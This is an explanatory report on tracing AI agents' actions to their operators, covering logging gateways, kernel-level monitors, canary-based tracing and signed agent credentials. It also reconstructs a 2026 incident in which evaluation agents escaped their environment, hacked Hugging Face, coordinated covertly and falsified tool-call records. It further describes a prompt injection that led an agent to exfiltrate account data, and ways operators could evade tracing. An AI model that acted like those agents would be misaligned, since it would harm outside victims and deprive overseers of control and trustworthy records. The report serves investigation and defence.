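The argument is sound, but it comes close to restating its premise that the log contains no information about delegations. It doesn't show how often a sensible guess would be wrong, and in many real logs the accounts and times would make one grouping far more plausible than the others. Another example in the paper, with six events, is meant to show that grouping by trace differs from grouping by tool, but one trace contains all the Google Drive events and nothing else, so the two groupings are the same.

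Mishra and Sharad also simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with trace identifiers on 60–80% of events. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's events for tasks with parallel searches and 4% for tasks with many retries. A delegation's events were scattered across a median of 35 unconnected groups for the parallel-search tasks and 55 for the retry-heavy tasks.

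Methods that also used time windows recovered all of a delegation's events in the median case. This measure ignores events that a method includes by mistake, so a method that put every event into a single group would get a perfect score. Mishra and Sharad also counted how many groupings fitted the same log, which would be a better guide to the ambiguity, but their text and results table are inconsistent about which method produced which count.

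The proposed solution is a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to every tool call as it happens. A subagent gets a new identifier that points to its parent's, so an investigator can trace the actions of both. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unbound, which distinguishes a missing record from an action that nobody delegated. The gateway issues the identifiers itself and ties them to a logged-in user, because a compromised agent could otherwise use an identifier that isn't its own.

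In a small test with real tool calls, this added 247 bytes to each record and no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. By design, the gateway correctly groups every call that passes through it, but it can't record calls that bypass it. The identifier also doesn't show why the agent acted. In the invoice case, the gateway would group the upload with the clerk's request, because the agent was using the authority the clerk had given it when it followed the planted line. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this limit and leave the question of intent to other methods.

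### Pairing model traffic with kernel events

System-level capture requires only control of the agent's machine, whereas trace identifiers require cooperation from every program involved. AgentSight, the monitoring tool by Zheng and colleagues, attaches probes to a standard encryption library's send and receive functions. The probes copy the agent's prompts just before encryption and the model's replies just after decryption. AgentSight then pairs the replies with kernel events.

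AgentSight addresses two of the mismatches. It reads the model's instructions despite encryption, and it traces the hundreds of flows from one shell command back to the process that ran it. In one test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a file of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, from which a second language model identified the attack. The researchers set up this single attack themselves, so the test shows that the pairing can work but not how often it does.

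AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden can follow delayed effects that AgentSight misses. In the AGENTS.md test, AgentLoupe's label on the file linked the second session to the one that had written the instruction. When Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden, a separate program on the machine read a file tens of seconds after the agent that wrote it had finished, and Agent-Warden still made the link.

| System | Study | Added running time | Test of the links |
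|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 0.4–4.9% | One attack and two other case studies; no error rate |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | 4.5–8.0% | Two attacks; no error rate |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 0.2–3.5% | One scripted sequence, found in 30 of 30 runs in each of four set-ups |

The studies measured running times on different tasks and machines, so small differences between their results mean little. Bao and colleagues did run AgentSight on their own machine, where it added 1.7–4.5% to the running time. Most of the time AgentLoupe added came from passing labels between processes and files. With label passing turned off, it added at most 3.1%.

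The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Agent-Warden earned its perfect score by reliably finding the same sequence, which the researchers already knew, and they didn't measure how often it makes false links in ordinary work. There is also no common test for comparing such systems. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of evidence from an agent's inputs to its actions.

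Monitoring tools can also lose records on a busy machine. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* found that one established system, CamFlow, lost 95–96% of its records in two of the test workloads. Another, eAudit, lost none but slowed network tasks by 5.9% and file tasks by 12%. Agent-Warden deliberately records only operations that succeeded, so that failed attempts don't create false links. An investigator would need another log to find out whether the agent had first tried and failed to send the ledger somewhere else.

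Another approach is to have the agent's runtime record the links itself. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that records which model call led to which tool call, and which tool call led to which operating system request. The runtime also lists any expected records that are missing. These links don't depend on timing, because the runtime writes them as it carries out each step. They show only the order of steps inside the system, and *Agent libOS* makes no claim about what in the prompt led the model to request a call.

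All these systems must be in place before the incident, on a machine the operator controls. If the vendor runs the tool on its own servers, the operator's kernel has no tool activity to record.

### Can an agent have a stable fingerprint?

The Blaster investigators could identify the worm by its fingerprint, without trace identifiers, but an agent's actions vary from run to run, even for the same request. An agent may abandon a plan after an error, divide a task in ways the user didn't expect, or start subagents. A search for one exact sequence of tool calls would therefore miss many runs of the same agent on the same task.

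The runtime is more consistent than the model, so an investigator with access to a disk could recognise OpenClaw, for example, by its folders and log format. But this identifies the software, not its operator, just as port 4444 pointed to Blaster but not to the machine that launched it. Everyone who installs the same version has the same files, and an update can change them.

Any agent that uploads the ledger must first read it and then send enough data to contain it. An investigator could search for those two events in that order, whatever the agent did in between. But a backup program or an employee with a web browser would produce the same two events. General rules for detecting malware have the same weakness.

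Mishra and Sharad suggest a looser pattern that ignores the order of events and lists the combinations of tool, action, resource type and sensitivity that appear under one delegation. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches the customer database, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. The last two steps add new combinations to the list, so the software would flag them for review.

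Such a profile can show that an agent has started to behave unusually, but it isn't a good way to recognise the agent. Agents that handle invoices at two different firms may have almost identical profiles. An agent that follows an injected instruction may also depart from its profile at the step the investigator wants to attribute.

To find out whether a more distinctive pattern exists, researchers would have to run one agent many times and measure how often the pattern appeared, then measure how often other agents and people produced it. None of these studies reports either rate. For now, a behavioural pattern can help an investigator decide which records to examine first, but tying an action to a particular session still requires a shared identifier or a link recorded when the action happened.

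## How was the agent behind the Hugging Face intrusion identified?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was operating the agents to test their hacking skills, but neither company linked the intrusion to the test until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. They did so by comparing credentials, an account name and a hostname. OpenAI was also the model vendor, so it held records that an operator and a vendor would normally hold separately.

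### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but not to any company. A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped detect the intrusion, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. Hugging Face described thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. It guessed that the attacker had built the agent on a tool for security research, but many operators could have used the same tool.

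Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents used. It might have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If it was open-weight, there might have been no vendor with logs to search. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own involvement.

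### Matching the sandbox's logs to Hugging Face's

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had taken over a code sandbox belonging to a customer of a cloud company and used it as a base. The evidence came from some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from this sandbox while shutting down the intrusion.

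The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from those logs and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The investigators matched each action to a shell command or a submission to the sandbox. They then correlated the actions with Hugging Face's own logs, in particular those from the machines that process datasets, the API and the pod (a group of programs that run together) where the agents had gained a foothold.

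The sandbox was a stepping stone, like the machine called Sahib in the second Blaster experiment. Hugging Face could trace the intrusion back to it from its own logs, but the agents' commands were in the sandbox's logs, which a victim can't usually obtain. Network flows would have been a poor substitute, because the agents passed commands and results through datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, and a compromised machine could therefore receive commands without contacting an unfamiliar address.

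Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the whole action log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. The attacker had split up and encrypted many of its payloads, and the investigators deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

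Hugging Face first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company didn't name those models, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a press account, they were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

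The figure of 17,600 includes only what the investigators could recover. They had only some of the sandbox's logs, and OpenAI later found that agents had also reached Hugging Face through other public web services. The reconstruction could establish in considerable detail what had happened to Hugging Face's machines without identifying the operator.

### How the two investigations met

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted internally. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but the dates for the recovered actions come from Hugging Face.

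| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports a port sweep, and responders trace it to ExploitGym |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an Artifactory outage and finds that someone has taken administrator control |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine first returns internal data to an agent |
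| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, about the effect on its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual activity by Artifactory accounts |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and this activity, rather than the Hugging Face intrusion, triggered that day's alert. The monitoring tool detected unusual calls to the service that manages identities and permissions. Responders linked the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs that afternoon.

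The responders also examined a file that agents had stored with an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there, which the agents had used to store stolen credentials and attack tools. The responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the account's files, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace those credentials.

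Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. It also said its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, said his favourite detail was that OpenAI discovered its role by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials the company had already cancelled because of the attack.

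### How strong were the shared identifiers?

The three identifiers differ in strength as evidence. A credential is a long string, so it is very unlikely to appear in two investigations by chance, but more than one intruder can steal it. Some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used were already exposed on the internet, and OpenAI doesn't specify which two matched. If those two were public, another intruder could have had them too. So OpenAI says the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

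The Organization 1 account has a similar weakness, because the agents had found its password in a public archive. However, two unrelated attackers are much less likely to have used both the same stolen credentials and the same storage account. The hostname was the only one of the three clues that pointed to OpenAI by name. It belonged to an internal server, so an outsider would have had little reason to mention it, except perhaps to frame OpenAI. Framing is very unlikely, because the transcripts of OpenAI's own agents record the attack as it happened.

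This was classical log correlation, but the values matched in the Hugging Face case lasted for days and identified a campaign, while the addresses and ports in the Blaster trace identified a single connection. The match therefore didn't depend on the clocks, but it also couldn't assign any particular action to any particular agent.

Unlike the Blaster researchers, neither company could search all the logs. Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure contained no hostname or account name for another company to look up. It also contained no canary, a planted signal that a model vendor could search for in its logs. OpenAI doesn't report when Hugging Face first found the Artifactory hostname, so it's unclear whether an earlier exchange of information would have identified the agent.

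### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI's monitoring had come close to identifying the agent more than three weeks earlier. On 27 June, it raised an alert for a port sweep like those in the Blaster study. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

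So the technical part of the attribution had succeeded two weeks before any Hugging Face machine returned data to an agent. Stopping the run might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI shut down the compromised Artifactory server on 5 July, rebuilt it and started new evaluations on 7 July, and agents in the new runs found another way out. But the staff would have had reason to suspect their own agents when Hugging Face described an autonomous attacker with security-research tools.

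In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the agents' message board or appreciate its importance. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but it was asking as a possible victim. Neither company knew until three days later that they had a common problem.

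OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for Artifactory, which made the agents harder to tell apart. The shared login worked against one aim of OpenAI's network controls, which was to address "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions".

It can't explain the whole delay, though, because OpenAI removed the login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the arrangement delayed its investigators. Removing the login may not have helped much, because one agent in the later runs observed that it could browse Artifactory without logging in.

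OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But the June alert also reached the right people, and they let the evaluation continue.

### How many agents, and which model?

The opening of Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes the attacker as one agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models. But OpenAI's records revealed hundreds of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed count. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent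 six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information from the text.

They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning text and about 1.2 million message board entries. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

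OpenAI attributes the main chain of events to the internal model. Agents using it found exposed Hugging Face credentials, obtained data from a production machine, and then reached private code and other internal services. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had smaller parts. One created a repository with an exposed credential, another ran code on a different production machine but got little further, and a third read ten protected rows of a dataset.

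This division would have been very hard to see from Hugging Face's side. The agent that read the ten rows had taken its credential from the message board, where another agent had posted it. A log of the request might show the credential and the rows, but an agent running on either model could have sent the request.

Messages on the board were also hard to attribute, because agents chose their own names and nothing stopped one from using another's. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and caused an unwanted reaction. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that the same agent had written two messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys, but they had signed only 429 messages.

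Wijk and colleagues therefore needed the transcripts to establish which agent wrote each message. They drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had AI agents search for the tool call that sent each one. The search found the exact call for 93 messages. For six others, it identified the agent, or a script the agent had written, but not the call. Some of these calls were missing because the transcript ended too early or because a reset of the agent's container (its isolated workspace) had erased part of the record.

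### Rebuilding the times

Each transcript had a start and an end time but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues used moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, 90% within about a minute and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

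The test is biased in the method's favour because known times tend to come in groups, which makes them easy to predict from each other. Still, the estimates fit OpenAI's event table well. Both accounts put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, the first release of internal data at about 04:40 on 11 July and the first command on a Hugging Face machine shortly after 16:00 that day. The two accounts aren't fully independent, since both use OpenAI's data.

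Estimates like these are good enough for a history of the attack, but less suitable for matching a transcript to Hugging Face's logs by time alone. Hugging Face recovered an average of 2.7 actions a minute, so a window of one minute on either side of an estimated time would contain about five actions on average, and probably many more on 11 July, when activity peaked.

### Why did the agents do it?

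Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. This fits the evidence on its own systems, where the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI also says the agents' motive was to find solutions.

The transcripts suggest a slightly different motive. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce flags, the secret strings that the test accepted as answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

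The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI didn't use one that read transcripts. They could simply have submitted their flags. A record of the files they took could not have shown that they attacked because of a mistaken belief.

The evidence for this account comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive in about 60% and solutions or runs as the main motive in about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they found errors in its work elsewhere.

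The case for ruling out a request by the operator is stronger. The operator instructed each agent to use one specific vulnerability in its assigned target. Several agents recognised that they were going further, and one reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some tasks may have been impossible by the permitted route. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The operator's choice of test was therefore one cause of the attack, although nobody at OpenAI asked for it.

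An agent's own choice is harder to separate from the influence of other agents. In 25 of the 100 transcripts, the classifier found that the agent had joined partly because another agent had assigned it work or because the agents were dividing up the job. Such an assignment resembles an injected instruction in that its writer had no authority over the agent that read it. But no outsider had planted it, and the agents that wrote and followed these messages often had the same goal. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may have made them more likely to accept the assignments.

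OpenAI has been identified as the operator, but what it should be held responsible for is still unsettled. Schneier asks why the US authorities haven't charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended.

### Where the accounts differ

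Reports of the attack's length differ because they measure different things. The Decoder reports 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face used that figure for the time the agents spent inside its systems, which fits OpenAI's first confirmed release of data on 11 July. The 17,600 actions cover about four and a half days, including preparation in the outside sandbox. Hugging Face's record begins six hours before the first code execution that OpenAI lists there, possibly because Hugging Face counted submissions to the sandbox as well as commands.

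Other differences between the accounts are harder to resolve. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. The Decoder, citing an earlier update from OpenAI, reports compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. OpenAI's later report describes attacks on Hugging Face and one other service, and names only some of the services where agents used exposed credentials.

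The agreed period for the independent assessment began on 26 June, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, so the assessment adds little about the missed alert of 27 June. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the assessment's scope.

The most important disagreement is about the transcripts. OpenAI found that agents had tried to falsify the record of their tool calls, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the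 transcripts OpenAI shared. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests aimed at a scorer the agents imagined, but couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

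## Can a victim trace an agent to its operator?

Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only after OpenAI got in touch. Another victim, Services Australia, waited much longer to hear from OpenAI. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency. On 19 June 2026, it broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

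OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed it the following afternoon. In the tabled timeline, the agency's investigation starts with that email. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response.

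### Each side has half of the evidence

A victim depends on being told who the operator is because the evidence is split between the victim and the model vendor. The victim can see what the agent did and where its traffic came from, but neither identifies the vendor or the account. The vendor's log records the account, but not what the agent's tools did with the model's replies. Even if the victim complains, the vendor cannot quickly pick out the right session from all those running at that moment.

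Investigators can already trace an agent to its operator through platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for a single incident, but object that every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, while one operator can run many agents at once. Human attackers pose the same problem, but agents can cause more incidents, including some that no operator wanted.

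### Placing a canary and searching for it

Chocron and colleagues propose placing a canary where the agent will read it and then looking for it in the vendor's logs. Their protocol has five parties: the agent, its operator, the model vendor, the victim, and an authority acting for the victim. It doesn't need the operator's cooperation. Suppose someone reports harassment by a customer-retention agent. The tracing then takes four steps:

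1. The authority draws up a list of *n* possible canaries that suit the conversation. It picks *k* of them at random, keeps the choice secret and works them into the victim's side of the conversation.
2. It notes the time *τ* when the agent received them. It then sends each participating vendor the chosen set *K*, a threshold *m* and a time window from *τ* − *δ* to *τ* + *δ*. The margin *δ* allows for queues and inaccurate clocks.
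3. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and counts how many members of *K* appear in the text sent to the model.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that reach the threshold and looks up their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account holder, or pass the candidates to the authority for further investigation.

If *F*(*x*) is the set of canaries the vendor detects in session *x*, the matching rule is:

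|*F*(*x*) ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

The protocol relies on the agent passing what it reads to the model, which leaves a copy in the vendor's log under an account.

Placing a canary is fairly easy if the agent accepts messages or calls. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next. An intruder working through a range of network addresses is predictable, so the authority could leave a marked file on a machine later in that range, with a trigger that records when something opens it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the trace fails, but it doesn't cast suspicion on anyone else.

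### Exact strings and properties of the content

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. A random code is very unlikely to turn up in another session, so one is enough, and *k* and *m* are both 1. However, ordinary processing can destroy the code. Speech recognition may mishear it, a browsing tool may strip it out with a page's formatting, or the agent may drop it when summarizing a long session. An operator who wants to avoid tracing can have another model paraphrase everything the agent reads.

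A semantic canary is a property of the content that should survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. A single property, such as a customer's anger, can match many sessions, so the vendor looks for a combination. The vendor detects these properties by running a classifier on either the session's text or the model's activations, which are the internal values the model computes while processing the text.

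To build their lists, Chocron and colleagues had a language model propose properties and estimated how often each occurred in 500 ordinary items. They kept the moderately common ones, because a rare property would be conspicuous and a very common one wouldn't narrow the search much. They also chose properties that the agent needs for its task, so an operator who removes the canaries should also make the agent worse at that task. For example, a scam agent that can't tell whether its target is worried or angry should be worse at scamming.

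### How well the search worked

The researchers tested the method on conversations, web scraping and intrusion. They generated 200,000 synthetic conversations with a small open model and had a model rewrite one user message for each canary. For web scraping, they marked 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For intrusion, they ran an agent against fifteen practice websites, each with a hidden flag to recover.

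When nobody filtered the input, searching for exact strings recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier that reached the intrusion agent. On web pages, the result depended on whether the string survived the agent's preprocessing. The researchers plot eight visible placements out of thirty, and strings in each of the eight survived more than 60% of the time when a language model extracted the page's content.

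With semantic canaries, missing fewer sessions means accepting more false matches. The table gives results with five canaries per session. "Rephrased" means a filter reworded all incoming text without knowing the list of possible canaries. "Replaced" means the filter knew the list and tried to change every listed property it found. The last column is the share of unmarked sessions that matched when no filter was used.

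| Setting | Canaries needed | Found, no filter | Found, rephrased | Found, replaced | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Intrusion sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low false-match rate produces many suspects at a busy vendor. If 10,000 unmarked conversations were active in the window, an invented figure, the vendor could expect this many false matches:

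10,000 × 0.015 = 150

The right session would probably be among the matches, along with about 150 wrong ones. With nine canaries and a threshold of six, the false-match rate falls to 0.20%, or about 20 sessions, but the search finds only 79.0% of marked conversations. The authority could instead repeat the test with a new random set and keep only the sessions that match both times. About two false matches would remain if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a long conversation that matches by chance once is more likely to do so again. Chocron and colleagues intend for people to review the list of matches.

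The detection rates may also be somewhat inflated. The marked web pages and intrusion sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length, so the extra text may have helped the classifier. The false-match rate for intrusion is based on only 150 sessions.

The computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. In a benchmark with up to 13,000 documents, the time for an exact-string search grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the tokens that vendors already store was about twice as fast as searching characters. The benchmark didn't cover semantic canaries, which require the vendor to run a classifier on every active session and keep the necessary data for a short time, so there is less evidence that semantic search would scale to a large vendor.

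### Operators who try to evade the search

Replacing the listed properties worked much better on conversations than on web pages. A page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and body text, so some of the evidence usually survives. In the conversations, each canary was in a single message. The weakness is serious because scam conversations are one of the main uses Chocron and colleagues have in mind.

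Using more canaries helps. To prevent a match, an operator must remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 members of *K* without knowing which properties the authority chose. If a filter always removes the same *s* properties from the list of *n*, and the classifier finds all the others, the chance of evasion is:

P(no match) = Σ C(*s*, *l*) × C(*n* − *s*, *k* − *l*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), summed from *l* = *k* − *m* + 1 to the smaller of *k* and *s*

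C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose the list has 30 properties and the filter removes 15. With five canaries and a threshold of three, the operator evades the search half the time. With nine canaries and the same threshold, the chance falls to about 5%, but more unmarked sessions would also match by accident. The operator would have to remove 28 of the 30 properties to be certain of evading the search.

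The researchers argue that this much rewriting would make the agent less useful, but their evidence is mixed. In conversations with nine canaries, replacement doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. They didn't measure whether the agent became less persuasive. For intrusion, the share of flags the agent recovered fell from 31% to 9% with seven canaries, but rose slightly with five, from 21.4% to 25.0%. Each five-canary figure comes from 28 sessions, too few to measure the effect well.

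An operator who also knows *k* and *m* can defeat the search by discarding every session that contains at least *m* of the listed properties, but many ordinary sessions contain that many too. At the strict thresholds the researchers chose for this test, the operator would have to discard 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of intrusion sessions. Someone scraping websites might accept losing nearly half the pages, but a scammer could hardly ignore more than four in five replies.

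### Where canary tracing can't help

The protocol covers only agents that use a vendor's model, not those that run an open-weight model on private hardware. Chocron and colleagues expect many malicious operators to keep using hosted models because those models are capable and convenient. They cite a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets. A group that feared being traced would have a reason to switch to an open-weight model on its own hardware.

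The vendor also has to keep suitable logs, search them honestly and hide the request from the operator. Since the victim may not know which vendor is involved, the authority has to ask several. A customer whose contract bars the vendor from retaining data might be impossible to trace.

The victim also needs continued contact with the agent, or a canary already in its path. Services Australia found out about its intruder months too late to plant one. But an exact-string search can use existing text if the text is long enough and unique within the time window. The Medicare agent obtained a list of files on the server, and that list might have served as a canary if the agency had noticed the breach and known when it happened. In the invoice case, a supplier who discovers the fraud has dealt only with the fraudster and cannot put a canary in front of the furniture maker's agent.

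The search also affects uninvolved customers, because the vendor scans the inputs of every customer active in the window. Unrelated text stays with the vendor, but a false match could lead to an investigation of an innocent account. An authority could also misuse the method to find out whose agents read a particular web page. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep records for audit. These safeguards depend on the vendor and the authority following the rules.

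### Agents that identify themselves

Agents can also identify themselves in advance, so that the victim's own log contains a name. The simplest identifier is the User-Agent field of a web request, which any program can fill in as it likes. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a fuller identifier: a file that lists an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and cryptographic keys.

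Signed requests make an identifier harder to fake. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the agent's software holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. It signs each request and includes that address. The remote server fetches the public key, checks the signature and can log the address as a verified identifier. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, states that a valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message, but not who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request.

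The signature may cover only a few parts of the request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it must include the destination's domain, but covers the body only if the agent adds and signs a digest, a short value computed from the body's contents. If the furniture maker's agent signed its upload without a digest, the signature would link the request to the agent's key but wouldn't prove that the ledger was the file it sent.

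If someone steals the key, the thief's requests look genuine. The draft has no way to revoke a key. The owner can remove it from the published list, but servers may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies, which in the draft's example can take a day. Someone who captures a signed request can also resend it until the signature expires. Meunier and Major advise developers to give agents separate keys, because a server can't distinguish two agents that share one.

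The signer may also be someone other than the person directing the agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", which end users direct but whose requests are signed by the platform that hosts them. The server's log then identifies the platform rather than the user, much as a shared public IP address identifies a whole office. Meunier and Major recommend against keys tied to individuals, because websites could use them to track people.

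### Credentials that name the user and the agent

When an agent works in a user's account, the server's log usually contains a name, but the name may be misleading. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password. The program receives a token, which it sends with each request. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, published by Auth0, which sells login software, warns that the log can then make an agent's action look like the user's. If the furniture maker's agent searches the mailbox with the clerk's token, the email service may record only the clerk.

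A delegated credential can instead identify both the user and the agent. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), a draft for AI agents, adds the agent's identity to the request for the user's consent and requires the agent to prove that identity when it collects the token. According to WorkOS, another login-software company, the token identifies the user, the application and the agent. If the email service logged those fields, it could record that this agent searched the mailbox under the clerk's authority.

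The table compares what each method could add to the remote server's log.

| Method | What the server can log | What the entry leaves open | If someone steals or shares the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent name | A name chosen by the sender | Whether the name is true | Anyone can copy the name without stealing anything |
| Signed request | A verified web address and key | Which person directed the agent | A thief looks like the agent, and agents with one key look alike |
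| User's ordinary token | The user's account | Whether the user or an agent acted | A thief or another agent looks like the user |
| Token naming user and agent | The user, the application and the agent | What the user asked the agent to do | A thief looks like that agent acting for that user |

Additional checks, such as requiring a key that the thief doesn't have, can make a stolen token harder to use. Logs of how the agent obtained the token can also help. Auth0 recommends recording each time an agent retrieves a token and adding a run number, similar to a trace identifier, to every log. For sensitive actions, the system can ask the user for approval on a phone and record the answer. If the clerk had approved a request to upload the ledger, the record of that approval would be better evidence of consent than the token alone, though the clerk might have approved it without understanding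 why the agent asked.

### Standards and adoption

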